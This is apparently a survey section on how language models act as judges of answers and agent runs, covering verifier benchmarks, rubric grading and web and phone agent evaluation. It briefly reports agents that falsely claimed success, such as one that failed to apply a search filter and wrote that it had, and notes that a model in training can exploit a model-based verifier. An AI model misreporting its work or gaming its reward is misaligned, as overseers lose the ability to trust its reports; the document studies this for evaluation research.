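### VerifierBench and CompassVerifier

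VerifierBench, by Liu and colleagues, covers more kinds of answer, including multiple choice, short text, formulas and sequences. The researchers began with over 1.3 million responses from more than 50 models. To filter out the easy ones, they first dropped responses on which three Qwen2.5 models of different sizes agreed, then had DeepSeek-V3 grade the rest with several prompts. Responses on which DeepSeek-V3's verdicts agreed became training data. People labeled the remaining responses, most of which went into the test set. The researchers left out proofs, open-ended questions and numerical answers with no clear margin of error.

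The human labels are "correct", "incorrect" and "invalid", the last mainly for responses that were cut off or repetitive and for faulty questions. The main results count "invalid" as incorrect and average over mathematics, general reasoning, knowledge and science:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | F1 on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.9% | 42.1 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 59.1 | 34.9 |
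| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1% | 70.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1% | 69.8 | 42.0 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 85.0% | 80.4 | 71.0 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8% | 87.7 | 80.8 |

These figures are much lower than the judge would get on everyday answers. Fewer than 40% of the test items are correct answers, so a judge that marked every answer wrong would be right roughly 60% of the time, slightly more often than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The filtering put the Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek-V3 at a disadvantage, because the test consists largely of items on which their verdicts conflicted. The models also had to give a verdict without reasoning first. Answers that are sequences were the hardest to grade, since a verifier has to check every element. The researchers compared CompassVerifier-7B with general models and rival verifiers of similar size, none of which reached an F1 of 40 on sequences.

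CompassVerifier is a family of models that Liu and colleagues trained for this task. To teach the models about notation, they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite reference answers in up to three equivalent forms and checked the results with algebra software. They also added examples based on the errors human reviewers found in 5,000 graded samples. These two additions raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version from 84.0% to 87.5%. Most of its lead over a general model of the same size therefore came from the rest of its training on graded answers, many of which were from the same collection as the test.

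The 32B version of CompassVerifier outscored DeepSeek-V3 on the hard part of VerifyBench, a separate benchmark, by 89.7% to 81.8% with the prompt that Liu and colleagues wrote and by 86.8% to 78.6% with the benchmark's own prompt. On Principia VerifyBench, however, it made 14 errors, one more than Qwen3-4B, a general model an eighth of its size. Specialized training can make a small verifier competitive with a large general model, but the advantage doesn't extend to every kind of answer.

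### Correct answers that the reference omits

A judge that recognizes equivalent wording can still mark a correct answer wrong if the reference is out of date or leaves out a valid answer. One question in the study by Feng and colleagues asks for the largest city in Ohio. The references all list Cleveland, but the correct answer is now Columbus. A judge given only the references marked Columbus wrong.

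Feng and colleagues took 998 trivia answers from an existing dataset and had two annotators check 400 of them. The annotators saw the question and the answer but not the references, and looked up the facts themselves. After weighting the results to represent the full set, they estimated that about 30% of the answers the dataset marked incorrect were factually right, while only about 4% of those it marked correct were wrong. In an earlier sample of 624 answers, a pass-or-fail judge with the references wrongly failed 66 and wrongly passed 5. Most of the wrongly failed answers had incomplete references.

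Feng and colleagues then built a grader called FactForm, which works as follows:

1. A language model writes up to three Wikipedia searches from the question alone and condenses the results into a short factual note. It doesn't see the answer, so the answer can't influence the evidence.
2. The judge decides whether the answer is equivalent to a reference, more specific, coarser, partial or different. An equivalent or more specific answer gets full marks.
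3. For any other answer, the judge checks whether the note supports or contradicts it.
4. If the note doesn't settle the matter and the answer differs from every reference, the judge uses its own knowledge.

A program converts these choices into a score between 0 and 1, deducting for any false statement about what the question asked. It also gives a small weight to the judge's own estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. The next table shows how far each method's scores for correct answers fell below 1, and the scores it gave wrong answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the judge in every case.

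| Method | Average shortfall on correct answers | Average score for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail judge, references only | 0.198 | 0.027 |
| The same judge with the factual note | 0.184 | about 0.006 |
| FactForm without the note | 0.115 | about 0.059 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 |

FactForm rejected far fewer correct answers than the ordinary judge, but gave wrong answers more credit. Adding the note to the ordinary judge mostly reduced the credit it gave wrong answers and led it to accept few additional correct ones. FactForm was much less strict even without the note, so a large part of its improvement comes from the grading procedure. FactForm's instructions let the judge look beyond the references when they don't match the answer, while the ordinary judge may use only the evidence supplied.

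The note can also introduce errors. When a question asked which number on the Beaufort wind scale means a gale, the reference was 8, but a loosely worded note said that a gale spans forces 8 and 9, so FactForm passed the wrong answer 9. When the references were adequate, the ordinary judge was more accurate than FactForm and cost about a quarter as much. FactForm's advantage may also depend on the judge model, since with GPT-6.1 Terra it had no clear lead in accuracy on the answers that all the methods scored. Factual evidence is therefore most useful when references are old or incomplete. The study covers only short English answers on topics that Wikipedia describes well.

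### Combining rules and models

Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone when the rules have both high precision and high recall. Otherwise, they recommend a hybrid in which a model reviews only the answers that the rules reject. On the hardest of their four mathematics datasets, adding a small trained verifier to Math-Verify raised recall from 0.88 to 0.98, while precision fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. The hybrid also prevents a weak model from wrongly rejecting easy answers that the rules have already accepted. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model had a recall of 0.72 on this dataset by itself and 0.90 in the hybrid.

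A hybrid grader passes any wrong answer that its rules accept. These false passes hardly matter for whole numbers or short formulas, but the Principia results suggest that for matrices or piecewise functions, a strong judge should also review the accepted answers.

Developers also use verifiers to reward models during training, and the model being trained can exploit a model-based verifier even if that verifier is accurate on a fixed test set. For this use, Huang and colleagues prefer verifiers that return a verdict directly over those that write out reasoning first. *StudyBench* uses only its rules as a training reward, although they miss many correct answers, and keeps its judge for reporting scores.

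## Partly correct answers and grading by rubric

An answer can leave something out, add a false statement to a correct one, or get only part of a list right. A pass-or-fail verdict on such an answer depends on how much the grader requires for a pass. If the instructions don't specify this, two graders who agree about every fact can still reach opposite verdicts. A small change to a judge's prompt can also flip its verdict. Developers deal with this by adding labels between pass and fail, or by splitting the answer into criteria and grading each one separately.

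### One answer under three schemes

*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on written questions from the entrance exams of two Brazilian universities. It illustrates its grading with a question about the role of ATP, a molecule that supplies cells with energy, in muscle contraction. The reference answer is that ATP provides the energy to break the cross-bridges between two proteins, actin and myosin. An answer that describes ATP as the energy source and names both proteins, but doesn't mention the cross-bridges breaking, would be partly correct.

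| Scheme | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Fail from a strict judge, pass from a lenient one | 0 or 1 |
| Correct, incomplete or incorrect | Incomplete | 0.5, if incomplete answers earn half credit |
| Rubric with three criteria | ATP supplies energy: met. Cross-bridges come apart: not met. Names actin and myosin: met | 2/3, or 0.67 |

The rubric shows what is missing from the answer, but the score depends on which criteria were chosen. In this rubric, naming the two proteins counts as much as explaining what happens to them. An answer that wrongly claimed ATP joins the proteins together would also meet two of the three criteria and score 0.67, because no criterion penalizes a false statement. The person or model that writes the criteria therefore still has to decide how to give partial credit, but does so in advance.

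### Counting incomplete answers

An early test of three-level grading comes from Mankour, Chafai and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Finance Bench*. Human annotators labeled 330 answers to questions about companies' sustainability reports. "Incomplete" meant that an answer was on the right track but lacked key details. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then graded the same answers, using the questions and reference answers:

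| Human label | Judge: correct | Judge: incomplete | Judge: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (174) | 120 | 36 | 18 |
| Incomplete (63) | 14 | 24 | 25 |
| Incorrect (93) | 4 | 6 | 83 |

The judge chose the same label as the annotators for 227 answers, or 68.7% (Cohen's kappa about 0.51). Agreement rises to 83.9% if "correct" and "incomplete" count as one label (kappa about 0.64), and to 78.2% if "incomplete" counts as "incorrect" instead (kappa about 0.57). Much of the disagreement involved the "incomplete" label. Of the 63 answers that annotators called incomplete, the judge labeled only 24 the same way, marking 25 incorrect and 14 correct.

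The choice of measure can change which judge looks better. When "correct" and "incomplete" counted as one label, the small Llama-3.1-8B matched the human label on 280 answers and Claude matched it on 277. When the three labels were kept separate, Llama matched on 179 and Claude on 227.

Claude was also stricter than people, marking 41.8% of the answers correct compared with their 52.7%. Mankour and colleagues consider this a desirable bias for a benchmark because false passes would inflate scores. But this strictness lowers every reported score, and it can change a ranking if one model's answers are incomplete more often than another's.

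However, judges can sometimes use a middle label well. GPT-5.6-Sol, a much newer model, agreed closely with people when it gave full, partial or no credit for answers about disputed facts, though the references in that benchmark also made partial credit easier to define.

### The 0, 2, 4 scale in Judge's Verdict

Han and colleagues tested 54 models as judges on the 1,994 answers that their experts had graded 0, 0.5 or 1. The judges used a metric from Ragas, an open-source library for evaluating language models. A score of 4 means that the answer exactly matches the reference, 2 that it partly matches, and 0 that it is inaccurate or addresses a different question, according to the *Nvidia Metrics* page of the library's documentation.

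Each judge grades the answer twice, with prompts that present the answer and the reference in different orders. This reduces the effect of any preference for the text in a particular position. If the two ratings are $S_1$ and $S_2$, the final score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{S_1}{4} + \frac{S_2}{4}\right)$$

If a judge returns 4 with one prompt and 2 with the other, the answer scores 0.75. Readers who see only a benchmark's mean score can't see this disagreement, but individual scores of 0.25 and 0.75 show which answers were borderline.

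Han and colleagues first required a judge's scores to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average, and 36 of the 54 models met this standard. They then compared each judge's kappa with the experts' agreement among themselves. They placed 27 judges in the top tier, meaning that their agreement was within one standard deviation of the experts' or higher. The table shows some of the results:

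| Grader | Average kappa with the experts | Top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.813 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.806 | Yes |
| Experts with one another | 0.801 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.792 | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.765 | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.756 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.730 | No |
| GPT-4o | 0.728 | No |
| GPT-5-chat | 0.720 | No |

Newer or larger models did not reliably agree more with the experts. GPT-5-chat scored below GPT-4.1, and GPT-OSS-120B scored slightly below the smaller GPT-OSS model. Very small models did much worse, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 had a kappa of almost zero. The kappas are more informative than the boundary of the top tier, since Qwen2.5-32B made the tier with 0.753 and Mixtral-8x7B missed it with 0.754. Mixtral-8x22B had the highest kappa, but it had also written some of the answers it graded.

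Four open-weight judges agreed with the experts noticeably more than the experts agreed with each other. Han and colleagues suggest that such judges may be better than a single person at finding the consensus, or may miss subtleties on which people reasonably disagree. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

### Longer numeric scales

A longer scale allows finer partial credit, but people and model judges may use the numbers differently. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement between the average human and model scores with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which equals 1 when the scores are identical and, unlike ordinary correlation, falls if one group consistently scores higher. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5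 scale, 0.840 on the 0–100 scale and 0.805 on the 0–10 scale.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. The scale of 0 to 5 was best on four of the six benchmarks that supplied the items, but 0 to 100 was best for rating how similar two sentences are, and 0 to 10 for rating chat responses. The human raters may explain part of the dip at 0 to 10, since agreement among the six men was also lower on that scale (0.836, against 0.904 on 0 to 5). Everyone could give fractional scores, so the study doesn't show whether six whole-number grades work better than 101. Many of the items were also rated for qualities such as toxicity, which have no reference answer to match.

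A judge's scores on different scales are not always interchangeable. Li and colleagues converted each judge's scores to a common range and compared them. Averaged over the six judges, agreement between scales was 0.949 for toxicity but 0.740 for chat responses. A developer who changes the scale partway through a project may therefore change the results even after rescaling the old scores.

### Splitting an answer into criteria

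Rubric grading replaces one broad verdict with several narrow ones:

1. A person or a model writes a list of short requirements, often by dividing up a reference answer.
2. The judge decides whether the answer meets each one.
3. A program combines the verdicts. It may calculate the share of criteria met, give some criteria more weight, or pass the answer only if it meets all of them.

In *BLUEX v2*, the Brazilian model Sabiá-4 writes the criteria from the official answers and then judges the responses. Each score is the share of criteria met, scaled to 0–10. To test the judge, Santos and colleagues had two people independently grade answers from five models, which produced 200 criterion checks. The two people agreed on 94.5% of them, with a kappa of 0.82. The judge agreed with one person on 89.5% and with the other on 87.0%, with kappas of 0.69 and 0.64.

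Most of the judge's errors were false passes. Santos and colleagues prefer this slight leniency to strictness in a benchmark that ranks models, whereas Mankour and colleagues prefer strictness. For ranking, whether the judge is lenient or strict matters less than whether it makes the same errors at the same rate for every model. Sabiá-4 was also one of the 21 models evaluated, and 200 checks are too few to rule out a small bias toward its own answers. The human graders used criteria that Sabiá-4 had written, so their agreement doesn't show whether those criteria omitted something important.

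Results in other fields vary. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-OSS-20B to check the reasoning of a model in training. The judge agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 criteria, with a kappa of 0.76. In law, *LexRubric* (2026) compared Qwen3.6-27B with three legal experts and found average agreement of 79.4% and a kappa of 0.59. These results show that grading an answer in parts doesn't guarantee accurate verdicts. They don't prove that law is harder to grade, because the judges and tasks both differ.

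*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without using human labels made judges agree more with one another but no more with people. If a developer rewrites a rubric until several judges return the same verdicts, the judges may all be applying the same wrong interpretation.

### RuVerBench: checking criteria on agents' work

Criteria are harder to check when the evidence is spread across a long document or trajectory. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark called RuVerBench. In each check, the judge receives the work and one criterion, and decides whether the work meets it. The benchmark contains 1,615 checks on research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens (word fragments), and 843 on coding agents' trajectories, which average about 49,400.

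Two groups of people labeled every item separately and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81). The researchers settled the disagreements by going back to the evidence. Before labeling, they had removed criteria that were ambiguous or combined several conditions, so an ordinary rubric may be harder to apply.

The labels are imbalanced, since the coding agents met 698 of the 843 criteria. Peng and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria that the judge passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails:

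$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

A judge that passes everything scores 50%, the same as random guessing. The researchers calculate this for four kinds of criteria in each field and average the results, some of which are below:

| Grader | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, average of the two groups | 94.5% | 90.5% |
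| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (open-weight) | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (open-weight) | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (open-weight) | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best judges come close to the human average. The two groups in that average differed widely on coding, where the hired annotators scored 94.8% and the researchers' internal group 86.2%, with GPT-5.4 in between. The comparison favors people, because any label both groups agreed on became the ground truth. GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B all scored above 85% on reports, but about 12 to 16 points lower on trajectories. GPT-OSS-20B scored only 59.2% on coding criteria about tool use, which may require checking every tool call in a run. Llama-3.1-8B,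 the smallest model in the table, did little better than guessing on reports and only somewhat better on trajectories.

The judges' main errors were accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion and adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one false pass, a coding agent's instructions required Chinese output, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English. In one false fail, a report described a filter for code that matches public sources, but Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the report because it didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

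A judge's strictness also depended on the task. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding trajectories and more permissive on research reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. A judge that is too lenient on one kind of work may therefore not be too lenient on another.

### Prompts, batches and votes

Peng and colleagues used a fifth of RuVerBench to test common changes to how a judge works. They instructed judges either to require explicit and complete evidence (the strict instruction) or to allow equivalent wording (the flexible one). On coding trajectories, the strict instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. On research reports, the two instructions had smaller effects, from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 2.4.

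The researchers conclude that weaker judges are more sensitive to prompts, but the large loss for Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six judges in this test, makes that pattern less clear. If the coding sample had the same mix of labels as the full benchmark, it contained only about 29 unmet criteria, so one changed verdict could move a score by roughly two points. The results give developers more reason to test a prompt with the judge they plan to use than to prefer any one wording.

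Grading several criteria in one call is cheaper because the judge reads the work only once. On reports, this changed scores by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. On coding trajectories, every judge became less accurate when it graded four or five criteria together, often by more than ten points. Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with just two criteria per call. Some of these losses may be exaggerated, because GLM-5.1's loss of 35.4 points with five criteria would take it from about 81% on the full benchmark to below chance. Still, the losses are consistent enough to favor one criterion per call for long trajectories.

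Repeating a judgment and taking the majority vote helped less. Five votes raised scores over a single vote by at most 1.1 points on reports and 4.3 on coding trajectories. Voting corrects occasional mistakes but reinforces consistent ones. With three independent votes, a judge that is right 90% of the time on a criterion becomes right 97% of the time, but one that is right 40% of the time drops to 35%. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong in most of its nine runs on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and using all nine votes lowered its overall score by 3.6 points. Other judges rarely change their verdicts, so voting has little to correct. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs.

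### When every criterion must pass

How a program combines the verdicts can affect a score as much as the verdicts themselves. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests AI assistants on 100 everyday tasks, 90 of which have rubrics. The rubrics contain 721 criteria, including 381 about safety, such as not revealing private information. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion for its task.

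One task asks an assistant to choose a restaurant for four people from a folder of 180 files. The assistant has to account for allergies, travel times and a restaurant that has closed for a private event. The user also asks for the exact files behind the decision about budget and timing. Of 846 attempts, 828 chose the right restaurant, but only 220, or 26%, met all nine criteria. Another 518 failed only because they didn't name all the required sources. If the score were the share of criteria met, each of those 518 attempts would get 8/9, and the average for the task would be at least 80%. Both scores are valid, but the first counts only attempts that met every criterion, while the second also gives credit for partly correct ones.

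The judge's errors also matter more under this method. Koc and colleagues had people check a sample of verdicts by their judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, which grades one criterion at a time without seeing the reference answer. It agreed with the human labels on 250 of 278 criteria (89.9%), with a kappa of 0.75. People confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. On safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes and 10 of 17 fails. Seventeen is a small sample, but a single wrong fail on safety makes an otherwise successful attempt count as a failure.

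Suppose an answer must meet ten criteria, and the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each one. The probability that a flawless answer passes is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

The judge is right 95% of the time on each criterion, yet it rejects four flawless answers in ten. The table shows how the pass rate depends on the number of criteria and the judge's false-fail rate:

| Criteria | 1% false fails | 5% false fails | 10% false fails |
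|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 12% |

If the score were the share of criteria met, and the judge wrongly failed 5% of the criteria an answer met, a flawless answer would average 95% however many criteria there were. Requiring every criterion to be met does protect against false passes. If an answer misses one of ten criteria and the judge has a 10% chance of overlooking the miss, the answer passes only if the judge overlooks it and also accepts the other nine, which has a probability of $0.10 \times 0.95^9$, or about 6%.

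Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a judge that misreads an answer may get several criteria wrong at once. The wrongly failed criteria would then be concentrated in fewer answers, so more flawless answers would pass. In the extreme case where all ten errors always occurred together, 95% would pass. Koc and colleagues compared verdicts on single criteria but not on whole tasks, so we can't tell from their check how many good attempts the judge rejected. To measure that, people would have to grade complete attempts.

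## Judging whether an agent completed its task

To grade an agent's run, a judge has to establish what the agent did. If a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest cereal, the judge has to check that the agent found the right box and bought it. The evidence for both is in the trajectory, which is often too long for the judge to read in full. Developers therefore have to choose which parts to show the judge, and that choice limits which mistakes the judge can detect.

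### Turning a trajectory into judge input

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, recorded the trajectories of web agents step by step. Each observation of the browser includes a screenshot and an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's buttons, fields and labels. The judge sees a shortened version of this record. These are the common ways to shorten it:

| What the judge sees | What it leaves out |
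|---|---|
| Final state only | Anything that happened earlier and is no longer on the screen |
| List of actions, often with the agent's reasoning | Whether the screen really changed as the agent believed |
| Sampled screenshots | Brief messages between samples, and data that no screen displayed |
| Summaries written by another model | Whatever that model overlooked or misread |
| Record of what changed in the environment | What the agent told the user, and actions that changed nothing |

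Showing a judge only the final state requires the least input. But if an agent sends a message and then returns to the home screen, the last screenshot doesn't show the message. A list of actions covers the whole run, but the agent's reasoning records only what the agent believed. In one run from Lù and colleagues, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and a judge that saw no screenshots accepted the claim.

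Summarizing a run before judging it adds another model that can make mistakes. In NNetNav, an earlier judge that Lù and colleagues tested, one model describes how each page differs from the one before. A second model reads the descriptions and rates the run from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counts as a pass. If the first model doesn't mention an error message, the second can't take it into account.

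Checking what an agent changed avoids most of the work of reading through its run. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use images and software tools in 16 kinds of simulated app. A program saves the state of the apps before and after each run and compares the difference with the expected changes. In one scenario, the agent reads numbers from product photos, works out how many items to buy and fills a shopping cart, and the program checks the cart's final contents. The saved states don't show how the agent behaved along the way, so a language model also grades the run against a rubric. A second judge checks that the simulated user behaved coherently, because a confused user can make a good agent fail.

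In the same study, Ma and colleagues traced 53% of failures among capable models to information that the agent misread from an image in an otherwise correct workflow. A judge that sees only the list of actions, and not the images, would miss the error in many of these runs.

### AgentRewardBench

Lù and colleagues built AgentRewardBench to measure how well judges grade web agents. It contains 1,302 runs from agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, which attempted 351 tasks from five benchmarks. Six experts on web agents labeled the runs for success, unwanted side effects and pointless repetition. A second annotator labeled GPT-4o's runs on WebArena and agreed with the first about success on 89.3% of them. Lù and colleagues don't report agreement for the other agents or benchmarks.

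The researchers tested 12 judges. Three were existing designs, including two versions of AER, which reads the agent's reasoning and actions plus the final screen. The other nine were versions of a simpler judge that receives the history of the run and either the final screenshot or the final accessibility tree. The table compares some of them with the benchmarks' own rule-based checks:

| Grader | Precision | Recall | F1 |
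|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67.1 |
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 75.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 72.7 |
| AER with GPT-4o, caption of the final screen | 67.7% | 71.9% | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 71.7 |
| NNetNav with Llama 3.3 | 52.5% | 82.4% | 64.1 |

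No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge passed had failed. The rules were more precise but marked 44% of successful runs as failures. For example, one agent correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the rule accepted only the name by itself. The rules' precision ranged from 100% on WorkArena to 25% on AssistantBench, whose tasks use live websites.

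The next table shows how these errors affected the agents' success rates on WebArena. The judge is GPT-4o with the accessibility tree.

| Agent | Experts | Judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overrated every agent, but unevenly, by about 5 points for Llama 3.3 and 19 for Qwen2.5-VL. It therefore ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, although the experts rated GPT-4o nine points higher. The rules also ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, but because they were too strict, rejecting more of GPT-4o's successful runs than of Qwen2.5-VL's. Adjusting every agent's score by the same amount would not fix either ranking.

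Many false passes came from judges that accepted the agent's account. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. In the cereal task, the agent only put the right box in the cart and said it had found it, but the judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the cereal. Another agent found the driving time the user had asked for but reported the task as impossible instead of giving the answer, and the judge passed this run too.

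An experiment with GPT-4o mini also suggests that judges rely heavily on the agent's account. Without the final state, the judge had 60.7% precision and 73.9% recall. Adding the accessibility tree raised these to 61.5% and 86.1%, while adding the screenshot instead raised them to 64.5% and 78.3%. The final state therefore helped the judge recognize successes but hardly helped it catch false claims. Precision was lower with both the tree and the screenshot than with the screenshot alone.

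The same judge was very unreliable at detecting side effects. Its precision was about 7% regardless of the input it was given, so more than nine in ten of its warnings were false.

### A retest with newer judges

These judges date from early 2025. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested newer models on 292 of the trajectories, 92 of them successful. Each judge estimated the probability of success, and an estimate above 50% counted as a pass. AUROC in the table, which doesn't depend on this cutoff, is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure.

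| Judge | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 0.933 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 0.918 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 0.907 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 0.874 |

Unlike the older judges, which passed too many runs, these passed too few. Claude Haiku 5.5's figures imply that it passed only 36 runs. Of those, 32 were successes, but it missed another 60. A developer using it would report a success rate of 12%, compared with the experts' 32%.

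The two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Subramanian used three of the five benchmarks and left out runs that annotators had labeled "unsure". The judges saw no screenshots, only the web addresses, actions, up to 400 characters of reasoning per step and a shortened accessibility tree of the final page. Nearly a third of the runs came from VisualWebArena, where tasks can depend on what a product looks like. A cautious judge that can't see the product has good reason not to pass the run, so the missing images may explain some of the low recall.

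The cutoff also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest AUROC but only middling recall, so a lower cutoff would recover more successes but add some false passes. Kev-4B, one of the study's small "decision models", which return a probability without writing any text, had the highest F1 at the 50% cutoff, with 88.0% recall and 65.3% precision. When Subramanian raised its cutoff until it was about as precise as GPT-5.6 with reasoning, its recall fell to 29.3%. Ranking the judges by F1 at a single cutoff would therefore have favored one that was worse at telling successes from failures.

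The four judges in the table still had difficulty detecting side effects, with F1 scores of 27 to 34%, compared with 84 to 90% for pointless repetition. Only 19 of the 292 runs had side effects, so the exact scores are uncertain. The side-effects question is also harder, because it asks whether unnecessary actions "could lead to" unintended effects. A judge can see repetition in the list of actions, but recognizing a side effect may require knowing what the user would have wanted.

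### MobileJudgeBench

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MobileJudgeBench, a similar test for judges of agents that operate Android phones. It has 931 runs from four agents, covering 289 tasks in 59 apps. Two to four graduate students labeled each run and discussed any disagreements. Before discussion, pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of labels. The final labels are 492 successes and 439 failures.

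The researchers combined six grading methods with five models. Five of the methods come from existing benchmarks and the last is a simple baseline that they designed. The table shows each combination's accuracy, in percent:

| Method and what the judge sees | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GLM-4.6V | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidArena: actions and screen contents as text | 88.2 | 87.7 | 79.0 | 83.9 | 84.6 |
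| A3, final state: last screenshot and its list of elements | 76.4 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 81.5 |
| A3, essential states: sub-goals checked against groups of screenshots | 78.1 | 83.7 | 81.3 | 81.9 | 80.0 |
| SPA-Bench: all screenshots, with taps marked | 90.6 | 89.8 | 84.7 | 82.2 | 80.1 |
| AgentRewardBench: last screenshot, elements and a summary of steps | 82.8 | 89.3 | 87.2 | 86.1 | 84.9 |
| Baseline: actions and up to 48 screenshots | 90.8 | 90.9 | 86.0 | 84.9 | 85.7 |

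The baseline was the most accurate method with three of the five models, and AgentRewardBench's method was the most accurate with the other two. The gap between the best and second-best method was within sampling error for every model. The baseline was significantly better in 15 of 25 comparisons with the existing methods and significantly worse in none. With GPT-5-mini, the baseline used about 3,500 tokens per run, compared with 21,900 for SPA-Bench's method.

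The baseline usually included every screenshot, because only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48. A stricter limit lowered accuracy only slightly. GPT-5-mini was 89.6% accurate with eight screenshots and 83.8% accurate with only the last one. Including more images at a lower resolution reduced accuracy to 86.7% with up to 192 tiny screenshots. These results apply to fairly short phone tasks, and a run with hundreds of steps may need more images.

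Wang and colleagues also tested WebJudge, a more elaborate method for web agents. It works in three stages:

1. A model extracts the key requirements from the task.
2. It scores each screenshot for relevance, in a separate call.
3. It decides whether the agent succeeded from the most relevant screenshots and the list of actions.

With GPT-5-mini, WebJudge was 87.6% accurate, about three points below the baseline, and used 20 times as many tokens. A 7-billion-parameter version that its developers trained on web runs scored 76.3%, lower than all 30 combinations in the table, evidently because its training transferred poorly to phones.

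Across the whole table, the choice of method accounts for 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of model for 21%. The rest comes from particular pairings. For example, SPA-Bench's method works much better with GPT-5-mini than with Qwen2.5-VL. Most of the method's share comes from the two A3 methods, which are the weakest overall. Without them, the choice of method accounts for 11% of the variation and the choice of model for 49%. A developer should therefore rule out weak methods first, after which a better model will probably help more than a more elaborate method.

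The baseline's precision with GPT-5-mini was 88.3%, far above the 70% ceiling in AgentRewardBench, but part of that difference comes from the mix of runs. Its precision and recall imply that it passed 95% of the successes and 14% of the failures. If it kept those rates on a set with 32% successes, like Subramanian's, its precision would be

$$\frac{0.951 \times 0.315}{0.951 \times 0.315 + 0.141 \times 0.685} \approx 0.76$$

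The same judge has much lower precision when most runs fail, because there are more failed runs it could wrongly pass. Comparing precision across benchmarks therefore requires knowing what share of runs succeeded on each.

### Strict and lenient models

Wang and colleagues looked for runs that at least four of the five existing methods misjudged. Mistakes shared by that many methods are more likely to come from the judging model than from how a method presents the run. There were 48 such runs with GPT-5-mini, 30 of them successes judged as failures, and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL, 71 of them failures judged as successes. Only 22 runs were misjudged this widely with both models.

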